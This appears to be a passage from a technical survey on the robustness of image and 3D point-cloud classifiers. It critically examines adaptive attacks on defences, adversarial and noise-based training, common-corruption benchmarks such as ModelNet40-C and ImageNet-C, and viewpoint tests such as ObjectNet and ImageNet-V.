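The other defence they tested, GvG-PointNet++, predicts the centre of the object from each small region of the cloud and ignores any region whose prediction is too far off, treating it as tampered with. Its designers had tested it only against attacks on the classification. Sun and colleagues attacked the centre predictions instead, so that the defence discarded too many regions for the classifier to work. Accuracy fell to 17.9% with a limit of 0.01, 8.1% with 0.025 and 0.0% with 0.05, so their claim of 100% success is true of this defence only from 0.05 upwards. Under the L2 budgets they tried, between 2% and 9% of the shapes were still classified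 correctly after the adaptive attacks.

Sun and colleagues then tested adversarial training, the defence that had worked best for images. It helped PointNet little. After training with seven-step PGD, the model had only 16.1% accuracy under a 200-step attack with a limit of 0.05. They attributed this to max pooling, which passes the training signal for each feature only to the one point in 1,024 that supplies the maximum. Their replacement, DeepSym, sorts the values from all the points and passes them through a small network. This raised accuracy under attack to 33.6%. Training with 20 steps raised it to 47.0%, compared with 18.5% for max pooling.

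A weak attack would have led to the opposite conclusion, that max pooling is more robust than DeepSym. Under single-step FGSM, the version with max pooling kept 72.8% accuracy and DeepSym only 61.4%.

### Attackers who do not know the defence

Ji and colleagues wanted to replace these scattered tests with a common one. They ran eleven attacks on eight networks, allowing shifts of up to 0.16 per coordinate, up to 100 added points and up to 200 removed points. Their best defence removes outliers, rebuilds the surface and uses adversarial training on several types of attack. It averaged 83.45%, compared with 67.06% without a defence.

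The attacks were not adaptive. Ji and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the type of network but not its parameters or defence, so they computed every attack on one separate, undefended PointNet. They argue that real attackers rarely know more. This threat model is reasonable for some uses, but it tests whether attacks transfer, and attacks on point clouds often do not. The test is mild, since even networks with no defence averaged 67.06%. DUP-Net fell from 84.5% to 0.0% under an adaptive attack, and the benchmark does not rule out a similar fall for the 83.45% result.

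Recalculating the averages from the individual results shows that they also include each network's accuracy on unaltered shapes. Over the eleven attacks alone, the average is 83.1% with the best defence and 65.1% with none. These are still averages over attacks, whereas robust accuracy counts a shape only if it is classified correctly under every attack. Under PGD, the strongest attack overall, the best defence averaged 73.9%, so its robust accuracy against the eleven attacks can't be higher than that. Small differences in the ranking also aren't very reliable, because for four of the networks, the results of two different defences under two attacks are identical to the second decimal, which suggests a copying error.

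Point clouds still have no widely accepted counterpart of AutoAttack, so everyone who proposes a defence chooses which attacks to run. Building such a standard would be harder than for images because it would need attacks that add and remove points as well as shift them, with an agreed limit for each.

APC, a recent defence by Jung and colleagues, is a small network that computes a correction for every point before the cloud reaches the classifier. They trained it on examples from three attacks and tested it on eleven, including those three. PointNet averaged 84.7% accuracy with APC and 6.0% without it. They describe the attacks as white-box but do not mention any that took the defence into account.

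Their figures for DUP-Net suggest that none did. They report 84.8% accuracy for it against Perturb, almost the same as the 84.5% that Sun and colleagues measured when their attack ignored the defence. They reported this six years after Sun and colleagues had reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to zero. Like DUP-Net, APC first deletes outliers, and the rest of it is an ordinary network that gradients can pass through. An adaptive attack on APC should therefore be straightforward to build, and the 84.7% is weak evidence of how APC would perform against one.

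Some of the attacks were also too weak to test even an undefended network. PointNet++ without any defence kept 80.9% accuracy under Perturb and 84.4% when the attacker added points. Two other attacks in the same table reduced its accuracy to below 2%.

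## Simulated noise and corruption

Researchers apply a fixed list of changes, called common corruptions, to a standard test set to test a classifier against noise, blur and missing points that arise without an attacker. They report the classifier's average accuracy on the corrupted data as its corruption robustness.

A classifier that correctly labels 9 out of 10 noisy copies of a photograph scores 90% on average but zero in the worst case. RobustBench has separate leaderboards for average and worst-case tests. For corruptions, Croce and colleagues average the accuracy over all corruption types and strengths, without searching for the worst case.

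Corruptions also change an image more than attacks do. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of about 2.8, more than five times the usual attack budget. A corruption is chosen without regard to the classifier, while an attacker uses the smaller budget to change the image in the most harmful direction.

### Random changes within the attacker's budget

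Probabilistic robustness lies between the two. It keeps the attacker's budget, here written γ, but draws the change at random:

PR(x, γ) = probability that f(x + δ) = y, for a random δ with every |δᵢ| ≤ γ

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 229 networks still classify an image correctly after it is randomly altered, using seven image datasets. AutoAttack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 0% accuracy. On images it had originally classified correctly, the same network still gave the correct label after 97.64% of random changes of up to 0.03 per value, which is close to the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. For 89.82% of those images, at most 1% of random changes caused an error. Adversarial examples therefore exist near nearly every image, but random noise rarely produces one.

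Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods that target it. This conclusion depends on which images they count, because they compute robust accuracy over all test images but probabilistic robustness only over images that the network classified correctly before the noise was added. The last two columns of the table show probabilistic robustness recalculated over all images, assuming that noise never corrects a misclassified image.

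| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Noise 0.03, initially correct | Noise 0.12, initially correct | Noise 0.03, all images | Noise 0.12, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| With uniform random noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 83.5% | 79.5% |

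Adversarial training looks best in both columns for initially correct images. Over all images, it is about 9 points worse than ordinary training under the smaller noise because it misclassifies many more images before noise is added. Under the larger noise, it is far better than ordinary training, but training with Gaussian noise (random values that follow a bell curve) does equally well, at 79.6%, and takes much less computation.

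Zhang and colleagues leave out images that the classifier gets wrong from the start, arguing that these have no meaningful robustness. But that is a reason to count them as failures, as robust accuracy does.

### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced the standard list of corruptions for photographs. They applied it to ImageNet to make ImageNet-C, and CIFAR-10-C applies the same idea to CIFAR-10. The list has 15 corruptions in four groups:

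- Noise: Gaussian, shot (the graininess of pictures taken in low light) and impulse (scattered pixels with extreme values).
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Some papers add another type, such as the speckle noise in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023). Each of the 15 standard corruptions comes in five severities, which gives 75 versions of the test set. An earlier version of the ImageNet-C paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), forbids training on any of the 75, because the benchmark is meant to test how well a classifier handles corruptions it was not trained on.

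That version also defines the usual score. For each corruption, it adds up the classifier's error rates over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

E₁ to E₅ are the classifier's error rates, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 ratios. A lower mCE is better, and AlexNet scores 1, or 100%.

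Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the score, but it gives extra weight to corruptions that AlexNet handles well. For example, if AlexNet's error rates are 10% on brightness and 80% on noise, and a new classifier's are 20% and 60%, the new classifier has a lower average error (40% against 45%) but a worse mCE over the two corruptions (1.375 against 1).

A second score, relative corruption error, first subtracts the clean error rate from every term, so it measures how much error the corruption adds. Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible differences in relative robustness between AlexNet and the much more accurate ResNets. The newer networks made fewer mistakes on corrupted photographs mainly because they made fewer on clean ones.

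### Adversarial training on corrupted photographs

Researchers disagreed for years about whether adversarial training makes classifiers more robust to common corruptions. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that L∞ adversarial training can sharply lower accuracy on ImageNet-C. It finds the same tendency on MNIST-C, a corrupted version of MNIST, and notes that two earlier studies found the opposite on small images.

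Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, traced much of the disagreement to the size of the perturbation budget. Earlier researchers had mostly used published robust networks, whose designers had chosen the budget with attacks in mind. Kireev and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with several budgets. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was about 74.5% after ordinary training, 82.7% after adversarial training at 1/255, and 73.8% at the usual 8/255. The larger budget lowers clean accuracy so much that the gain disappears.

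| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| L∞ adversarial, best budget | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| L2 adversarial, best budget | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |

On ImageNet-100, which contains a tenth of the ImageNet classes, even the best budgets gained less than one point. A small budget therefore explains why adversarial training helps on CIFAR-10-C but does little for larger photographs.

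Croce and colleagues found that robust networks on RobustBench, particularly those trained to resist L2 attacks, tend to do much better on CIFAR-10-C than ordinary networks. Many of the robust networks are also larger and had extra training data, so adversarial training may not explain all of the improvement.

The effect also varies by type of corruption. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that adversarial training raises accuracy under noise and many kinds of blur but lowers it under fog and low contrast. On the most severe contrast corruption, accuracy fell from 85.66% to 55.29%.

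The paper explains this by spatial frequency. High-frequency changes, such as noise, vary from one pixel to the next, while low-frequency changes, such as fog, vary slowly across the picture. Adversarial training makes a network much less sensitive to high-frequency changes but more sensitive to the lowest frequencies. An average over 15 corruptions can hide this tradeoff, which would matter a great deal to someone choosing a classifier for foggy roads.

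Adding Gaussian noise to the training images has a similar effect to adversarial training and takes much less computation. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) found that training with noise beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C overall, although adversarial training was better on every kind of blur.

Kireev and colleagues showed that the way noise is added during training matters. When they added noise to every training image, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 80.5%. The network had adapted to noise of that strength, and its loss was higher for stronger and weaker noise. In an image with thousands of values, random noise of a given strength nearly always has almost the same total length, so the network had hardly seen smaller changes. When they added noise to only half the images, accuracy rose to 85.0%, higher than that of their best adversarially trained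 network in the table.

### The 15 corruptions of ModelNet40-C

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ModelNet40-C, the counterpart for 3D shapes. It applies 15 corruptions at five severities to the ModelNet40 test set, giving 75 corrupted versions and about 185,000 point clouds in total. Five corruptions change the density of the points, five add noise, and five deform or rotate the shape.

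The six networks tested were PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN, RSCNN, PCT and SimpleView. RSCNN learns from the relations between neighbouring points, PCT is a transformer, and SimpleView classifies pictures of the point cloud drawn from several sides. The table gives their error rates after ordinary training on clean shapes.

| Corruption | What it does | Average error | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
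| Occlusion | keeps only surfaces visible from one viewpoint | 55.0% | 51.8% (RSCNN) | 59.2% (DGCNN) |
| LiDAR | the same, with points arranged in scan lines | 71.6% | 54.9% (PointNet) | 82.2% (SimpleView) |
| Density increase | adds points to a few local clusters | 13.8% | 10.5% (PointNet) | 16.8% (RSCNN) |
| Density decrease | thins out a few local clusters | 13.9% | 10.0% (PointNet++) | 17.3% (DGCNN) |
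| Cutout | removes clusters of 50 points | 14.4% | 10.7% (PointNet++) | 20.1% (SimpleView) |
| Uniform noise | shifts every point, all shifts in a range equally likely | 16.4% | 12.1% (PCT) | 24.6% (RSCNN) |
| Gaussian noise | shifts every point, mostly slightly | 15.6% | 13.9% (PCT) | 18.3% (RSCNN) |
| Impulse noise | shifts some points by 0.05 | 33.2% | 24.6% (SimpleView) | 46.2% (RSCNN) |
| Upsampling | adds points within 0.05 of existing ones | 17.6% | 14.0% (PointNet) | 20.1% (RSCNN) |
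| Background | scatters extra points around the shape | 48.0% | 18.3% (RSCNN) | 93.6% (PointNet) |
| Rotation | turns the shape by up to 15 degrees | 26.9% | 18.1% (PCT) | 36.8% (PointNet) |
| Shear | slants the shape | 16.3% | 11.5% (PCT) | 25.4% (PointNet) |
| Free-form deformation | bends the shape with a grid of 125 control points | 16.2% | 12.4% (PCT) | 21.3% (PointNet) |
| Radial deformation | bends it with a different formula | 16.6% | 13.0% (PCT) | 19.2% (RSCNN) |
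| Inverse radial deformation | bends it with a third formula | 15.9% | 12.6% (PCT) | 18.6% (RSCNN) |

The average error over all corruptions and networks was 26.1%, about three and a half times the 7.4% error on clean shapes. SimpleView had the lowest error on clean shapes, at 6.1%, but the second-highest on corrupted shapes, at 27.2%.

The occlusion and LiDAR corruptions caused by far the most errors. LiDAR is a type of laser scanner used on many self-driving cars. Sun, Zhang and colleagues simulated both corruptions by tracing rays onto the original CAD models from five directions around the object, looking down at 30 to 60 degrees. These five views replace severity levels. The other 13 corruptions have an average error of about 20% and lower the overall figure, which therefore understates the problem for a robot that always sees objects from one side.

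A few badly placed points do more harm than small shifts to all of them. The effect is clearest in PointNet, which had 12.0% error when clusters were missing but 93.6% when stray points surrounded the object. The max pooling that protects PointNet from missing points probably also makes it vulnerable to stray ones, because a stray point far from the object can supply many new maxima. PointNet++ and RSCNN use only neighbours within a fixed radius of each point, which excludes most stray points, and their errors with stray points were only about 18%.

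### Training against corrupted shapes

Sun, Zhang and colleagues then tried other training methods. They could apply adversarial training to only three of the six networks, because they found that the way the others group or sample points blocks the gradient. For that training, they used seven-step PGD and let each coordinate shift by up to 0.05. The most successful alternative was PointCutMix-R, which combines a random half of the points from each of two shapes and trains the network to split its prediction equally between their labels. The group averages for ordinary training in this table come from the individual results above.

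| Network and training | Clean error | All corruptions | Density | Noise | Transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, ordinary | 9.3% | 28.3% | 28.3% | 32.7% | 24.0% |
| PointNet, adversarial | 11.8% | 25.9% | 28.8% | 28.4% | 20.5% |
| PointNet, mixing | 9.4% | 21.8% | 30.5% | 18.0% | 16.9% |
| DGCNN, ordinary | 7.4% | 25.9% | 37.4% | 25.7% | 14.6% |
| DGCNN, adversarial | 8.1% | 20.7% | 36.8% | 13.8% | 11.5% |
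| DGCNN, mixing | 7.4% | 17.3% | 28.9% | 11.4% | 11.5% |
| PCT, ordinary | 7.1% | 25.5% | 34.8% | 28.1% | 13.5% |
| PCT, adversarial | 8.9% | 18.4% | 29.3% | 14.7% | 11.1% |
| PCT, mixing | 7.2% | 16.3% | 27.1% | 10.5% | 11.2% |

Adversarial training nearly halved DGCNN's noise error but left its density error almost unchanged. This fits the training attack, which shifts points but never removes any. Some of the gain comes from training on perturbations similar to those in the test, since the attack's 0.05 limit is also the limit for impulse noise and upsampling. But DGCNN must have improved on scattered background points too. Even if its error on the other four kinds of noise had dropped to its clean error of 8.1%, its background error would have had to fall from 53.1% to about 37% to produce the new average.

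PCT's density error fell by 5.5 points, so the DGCNN result doesn't hold for every network. But in all three networks, mixing lowered the total error more than adversarial training did and barely reduced clean accuracy.

Mixing also resembles some of the test corruptions. When a network is classifying a chair, half the points of a table are much like background noise. Sun, Zhang and colleagues found that each mixing method did best on the corruptions it resembled. PointCutMix-R had the lowest noise error, while RSMix, which keeps the two partial shapes apart, had the lowest density error.

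TENT, a method from image classification, instead adjusts the network during use, updating some of its internal settings for each batch of unlabelled test inputs. It reduced the average error to 47.6% under occlusion and 54.1% under the LiDAR pattern, better than any of the training methods. Combining it with PointCutMix-R lowered the average error over all corruptions to 15.4%. Researchers still test such methods on the same corruptions, and *MAMVI* (2026) also applies all 15 to ShapeNet.

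### Seven basic corruptions

Ren, Pan and Liu (2022), in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions*, reasoned that many different causes have the same effect on a point cloud. For example, an object in front of a chair, the chair's own back and a badly cropped scan all remove one region of points. They therefore used a simpler list of seven basic operations: scaling, slight rotation, jitter (Gaussian noise), dropping points anywhere, dropping local clusters, adding points anywhere, and adding local clusters. They left out adversarial attacks because these measure the worst case rather than what happens naturally.

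Their test set, ModelNet-C, belongs to a benchmark called PointCloud-C. Its usual score is again mCE, with DGCNN in place of AlexNet as the baseline. The names ModelNet-C and ModelNet40-C are easy to confuse, and some papers use the first for both datasets. *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (2026) still uses both datasets and reports mCE on ModelNet-C but the plain average error on ModelNet40-C.

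ModelNet40-C and ModelNet-C rank networks differently. PointNet++ had the lowest average error on ModelNet40-C, 2.3 points below DGCNN, but on ModelNet-C its mean corruption error (mCE) is 1.072, worse than DGCNN's 1. Part of the difference comes from the score, because mCE measures error relative to DGCNN's. Dividing PointNet++'s error rates on ModelNet40-C by DGCNN's gives an average ratio of 1.01, which eliminates its lead.

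Corruptions that sound alike can rank the same networks in opposite orders. When Ren and colleagues dropped local clusters of points, PointNet++ made 1.8 times as many errors as DGCNN. They attribute this to PointNet++'s fixed search radius, which leaves points at the edge of a hole without neighbours. In the very similar cutout test on ModelNet40-C, however, PointNet++ made about 30% fewer errors than DGCNN. The two teams trained the networks differently and removed the clusters in different ways, and such details evidently matter as much as the type of corruption.

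On both benchmarks, training matters more than network design. The best design that Ren and colleagues found had an mCE of 0.863. Training the ordinary DGCNN on shapes that they had bent and then mixed lowered its mCE from 1 to 0.590.

### Noise modelled on a laser scanner

In ModelNet40-C, Gaussian noise shifts every point by a random amount that does not depend on where the sensor is. In real LiDAR data, the error grows with distance and when the beam strikes the surface at a shallow angle. *ModelNet40-E* imitates this by placing a virtual sensor at a distance of 2 from the centre of the shape and giving each point its own noise level, built from two parts:

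distance part = a + b·r

angle part = 1 + c·(1 − cos θ)

Here r is the distance from the sensor to the point, and θ is the angle between the beam and a line perpendicular to the surface. The settings a, b and c increase from light to heavy noise. At the heaviest setting, c is 4, so the angle part grows from 1 where the beam hits the surface head-on to 5 where it grazes the surface. The benchmark also adds a systematic offset that depends on the angle, and replaces some points with random ones, about 1% under light noise and 4% to 8% under heavy noise.

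The table gives each network's accuracy, with the most accurate under heavy noise first.

| Network | No noise | Light noise | Moderate noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleView | 85.6% | 84.6% | 80.5% | 63.0% |
| Point Transformer v3 | 89.5% | 79.4% | 71.1% | 43.8% |
| CurveNet | 89.1% | 69.1% | 58.6% | 38.1% |
| DGCNN | 88.8% | 60.1% | 50.5% | 37.0% |
| PointNet | 88.9% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 33.8% |
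| PointMLP | 90.0% | 76.0% | 59.1% | 25.3% |
| PointNet++ | 91.6% | 70.9% | 52.8% | 16.2% |

PointNet++ is the most accurate network without noise and the least accurate under heavy noise. SimpleView does the reverse, although it was one of the weaker networks on ModelNet40-C. It draws the points as pictures, which may blur away small shifts but does not restore the missing side of an occluded object. The results do not separate the effect of the random points from that of the noise, so a dozen stray points could cause most of the steep fall in accuracy under light noise.

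The networks are also overconfident on noisy input. Under heavy noise, PointNet++ had an accuracy of 16% and an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 64 percentage points, which implies an average confidence of about 80%. A system that relies on the classifier's confidence to reject bad scans would let most of these errors through.

### Adversarial training aimed at corruption

In *Desensitizing for Improving Corruption Robustness in Point Cloud Classification through Adversarial Training*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) addressed networks' heavy reliance on a few points. They estimated each point's contribution to the correct answer with Shapley values, a game-theory method that averages how much a member adds to every possible group. They deleted the points that contributed most, distorted the remaining cloud at random, added a little noise, and trained the network on the result.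 They also trained it to give similar answers for the altered and original clouds.

The method is only partly adversarial. It deletes points chosen to degrade the classifier's performance, but its distortion and noise are random, and it does not search for the worst change within a perturbation budget. The experiments measure accuracy on clean and corrupted shapes, but not under attack.

On ModelNet40-C, the method raised the average accuracy of PointNet++ from 76.58% to 85.14%, and clean accuracy also rose slightly. The best mixing method reached about 82%. Accuracy rose from 41% to 52% under occlusion and from 32% to 54% under the LiDAR pattern, so the network still misclassified nearly half of these one-sided shapes. The figures for individual kinds of noise are less reliable because Tian and colleagues put some of the numbers they copied from the ModelNet40-C paper under the wrong headings.

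They also tested the parts of the method separately, without the training to match answers. Deleting the most important points raised LiDAR accuracy to 42%, while deleting random points raised it to only 33%. Random distortion had no effect on LiDAR accuracy but raised accuracy on rotated shapes from 80% to 88%. Each part therefore helped mainly with the corruptions it resembled.

Chowdhury and colleagues found the same pattern in a broader test. They retrained ten networks so that the internal representation of a rotated, noisy or partly hidden shape stayed close to that of the original, and tested them on ten classes of ModelNet40-C. Accuracy rose by an average of 10.5 points under occlusion and 13.4 under the LiDAR pattern, which both resemble the hidden surfaces used in training. The gains did not extend to other families of corruption. DGCNN's average, the best among the ordinarily trained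 networks, fell from 80.6% to 78.8%. Networks designed to ignore rotation were among the most sensitive to noise.

### What simulated lists leave out

Real sensors produce several corruptions at once, but these benchmarks mostly test them one at a time. An occluded chair in ModelNet40-C is missing its far side, but every remaining point lies exactly on the surface. ModelNet40-E adds noise that depends on the sensor's position but keeps the far side of the chair, which a sensor in that position could not have captured. A scan of a real chair is both incomplete and noisy, and usually includes some points from the floor. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their basic operations cannot fully reproduce real corruption, because scanners differ and the possible combinations of objects and backgrounds are endless.

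The lists also don't show how often each corruption occurs in practice. The average over ModelNet40-C gives occlusion the same weight as a slight thinning of the points, and counts three ways of bending a shape separately. Every scan a warehouse robot takes contains occlusion, but the robot may never scan a bent shelf. For a particular use, it would be better to average only the results for the relevant corruptions, weighted by how often they occur.

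Benchmark designers also choose how severe the corruptions are. Sun, Zhang and colleagues kept rotations below 15 degrees because they thought larger ones would confuse people too. Ren and colleagues also used small angles, reasoning that people mostly see objects from familiar viewpoints.

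## Changes of viewpoint and pose

The rotations in the corruption benchmarks are small, but a camera can approach an object from any side, and a robot may find a chair lying on its back. Turning a chair changes nearly every pixel that shows it without changing its class. If a dark chair leg in front of a white wall moves sideways by its own width, the pixels it had covered go from nearly black to nearly white. The usual L∞ budget on CIFAR-10 allows each pixel 3% of that change.

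The space of viewpoints is much smaller than the space of images. Six numbers (three angles and three distances) describe an object's pose relative to the camera, while an ImageNet picture has 150,528 values. The budget in a viewpoint threat model is a range of angles and distances, which an attacker can often search by trial and error.

### ObjectNet

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet*, a test set in which the photographer does not choose the view. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online job platform, to photograph objects at home with their phones. Each photograph had an assigned room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), camera angle (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and rotation (one of 50). The phone displayed a box in the required position, with faces labelled for that kind of object, such as the front and top of a chair. The worker lined the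 object up with the box, usually to within about 20 degrees. Workers saw no example pictures, because these might have led them to pick typical-looking objects.

Barbu and colleagues received 95,824 images from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000, which show 313 kinds of household object. In 23% of the images, the worker had photographed a screen instead of a real object. In other respects the test is easy, because the objects are near the centre of the image and other things rarely cover them.

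Of ObjectNet's 313 classes, 113 also occur in ImageNet. On ObjectNet's pictures of these shared classes, six networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's. ResNet-152 got 29% right. In a preliminary test, seven people named about 95% of the objects correctly. Retraining the network's last layer on 8 ObjectNet images per class raised its accuracy by about 10 points, to 39%, whereas 8 images per class had typically added about 37 points on eleven other datasets. Retraining on 64 images per class raised accuracy to 50%.

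It is harder to tell how much of the drop comes from pose. Barbu and colleagues report gaps between the best and worst conditions of 20 points for rotation and 15 each for camera angle and room. But they ranked the conditions separately within each class before averaging, which produces a gap even if the condition makes no difference. Each class has about 160 images, or about 40 per room, so chance alone would separate the best room from the worst by roughly ten points. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) notes that clutter may also cause part of the drop, because ImageNet networks mostly learned from pictures of single objects, while ObjectNet photographs show a whole scene.

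ObjectNet also measures average accuracy over assigned poses. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) points out that datasets of this kind can't measure accuracy from the worst viewpoint.

### Fire trucks upside down

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models in different poses to find ones that Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, gets wrong. They bought models of 30 vehicles and street items that belong to ImageNet classes. The classifier recognised 83% of the renderings from ordinary views, compared with 77% of ImageNet photographs, so the rendering itself did not make the objects hard to recognise. For the median object, it classified only 3.09% of randomly chosen poses correctly.

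That number overstates the danger on a road. The random poses include upside-down fire trucks, and many put the object far from the camera, where it fills only a small part of the picture. Most of the network's correct answers were for nearby objects.

A second experiment is more informative because it started from poses that the network had classified correctly. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 such poses and changed one of the six pose parameters at a time, trying 100 random values for each parameter.

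| What changed | Share of random values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Turn about the vertical axis (yaw) | 69% | 10.3 degrees |
| Tilt forwards or backwards (pitch) | 83% | 8.0 degrees |
| Tilt sideways (roll) | 81% | 9.2 degrees |
| Shift left or right | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Shift up or down | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance from the camera | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |

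These values are all medians. A hundred random angles are 3.6 degrees apart on average, so a finer search would probably find smaller turns that also cause errors.

AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. AlexNet's rate is weak evidence that errors transfer between networks, because it also misclassified 99.67% of random poses. ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 27.7% of cases, out of a thousand possible labels, which is better evidence that the networks fail in similar ways.

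Alcorn and colleagues also tried adversarial training by adding images of the 30 objects in misclassified poses to AlexNet's training data. Its error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%, so the network had mostly learned what those particular models look like from every side. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) explains that more data is not an easy remedy because it would take a very large number of photographs in unusual poses or a very large library of high-quality 3D models, and no such library existed at the time.

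### ViewFool and ImageNet-V

Renderings of purchased 3D models do not correspond to any real object that an attacker could photograph. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by using a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that learns from about 100 photographs of an object to render it from new viewpoints.

An attacker holding a camera can't hit one exact position, so ViewFool looks for a whole region of bad viewpoints. It adjusts a probability distribution p over viewpoints v to maximise

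average of L(θ, picture from v, y) for v drawn from p + λ · H(p)

L is the classifier's loss, as in other attacks. H is the entropy of p, which grows as the distribution spreads out, and λ sets the weight of H. With λ = 0, the bad viewpoints found for ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of only about 5 degrees around the vertical axis. With λ = 0.01, the standard deviation was about 22 degrees. The search needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works in a black-box setting.

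Dong and colleagues tested it on 100 digital objects, for which they could compare the NeRF's picture with a picture of the original 3D model. The table gives the share of pictures misclassified.

| Network | Random viewpoints | Viewpoints drawn from p | Centre of p, NeRF picture | Centre of p, original object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 54.0% | 88.8% | 98% | 91% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 47.5% | 82.1% | 92% | 88% |

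These rates include objects that the networks got wrong anyway, since both networks misclassified about 20% of pictures from natural viewpoints. A random viewpoint still causes far more errors than random pixel noise within the usual budget, which changed about 2% of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's correct answers.

The adversarial viewpoints also caused errors on real objects. Dong and colleagues photographed eight objects with a phone, ran the search, and filmed each object from around the viewpoint it had found. ResNet-50 misclassified 81% to 100% of the video frames for seven of the objects, including a school bus, a shoe and a keyboard. It correctly classified every frame of the eighth, an orange, which looks much the same from all sides.

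ImageNet-V contains 10,000 pictures of 100 digital objects, each shown from 100 adversarial viewpoints. Most of the 40 classifiers tested scored 70% to 80% from natural viewpoints, but the highest score on ImageNet-V was 49.85%, by a large transformer. Adversarial training against pixel changes did not help, and neither did training methods that had worked for common corruptions.

ImageNet-V is a fixed set of pictures of objects from viewpoints chosen to fool ResNet-50. For any other classifier, it tests whether those same viewpoints cause errors, so a new network can do well on it and still fail at other viewpoints. To widen the test, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) searched for several separate regions of viewpoints that cause errors for each object. They published a larger set, ImageNet-V+, in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*.

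### Later models on unusual views

Scores on both sets have risen a lot since 2022, mainly with CLIP and its successors, which learn from captioned web images and classify a picture by comparing it with the class names. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) tested several of these models in *Omniview-Tuning* and trained some further on 4.6 million captioned pictures of objects from many sides. For each object, their method finds the five views whose internal representations are farthest from the object's average and moves those representations closer to it. The table gives accuracy for networks of the same size. OOD-CV and MIRO are two other collections with varied poses.

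| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-V | ImageNet-V+ | OOD-CV, pose | MIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 75.4% | 60.3% | 45.8% | 47.9% | 38.0% |
| OpenCLIP | 75.2% | 65.7% | 53.2% | 52.4% | 42.3% |
| OpenCLIP, tuned | 77.3% | 72.2% | 69.8% | 57.3% | 50.0% |
| MetaCLIP | 79.1% | 77.3% | 66.4% | 58.9% | 48.1% |
| MetaCLIP, tuned | 77.7% | 79.3% | 75.4% | 57.0% | 46.4% |

MetaCLIP reached 77.3% on ImageNet-V without special training on viewpoints, which suggests that larger and better web collections supply many of the missing views. Viewpoint tuning raised its score on ImageNet-V+ by 9 points but lowered its scores on OOD-CV and MIRO by nearly 2 points. Some of the tuning pictures come from a dataset introduced together with ImageNet-V+, so part of the gain may come from their similarity to the test pictures. The tuned OpenCLIP improved on all four viewpoint tests, which is better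 evidence that the method works.

Chatbots that accept pictures have also been closing the gap to people, though unevenly at first. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues showed people and models 51 digital objects, upright and rotated, and asked them to choose between two names for each. On rotated objects, people scored 98.9%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7%, and the best of five image classifiers 70.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4 and Claude models of the time did clearly worse on rotated objects than on upright ones.

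The comparison favours people, because Ollikka and colleagues chose nearly half of the rotated pictures because they had fooled another network, EfficientNet, and took the wrong names from its guesses. On the rotated pictures that EfficientNet got right, the best classifier scored 82% and people were still nearly perfect. People lost much of their advantage when a picture appeared for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, so recognising a strange pose seems to take them extra processing time. EfficientNet failed on 14.5% of random poses, far below the 97% reported by Alcorn and colleagues, who also varied the distance.

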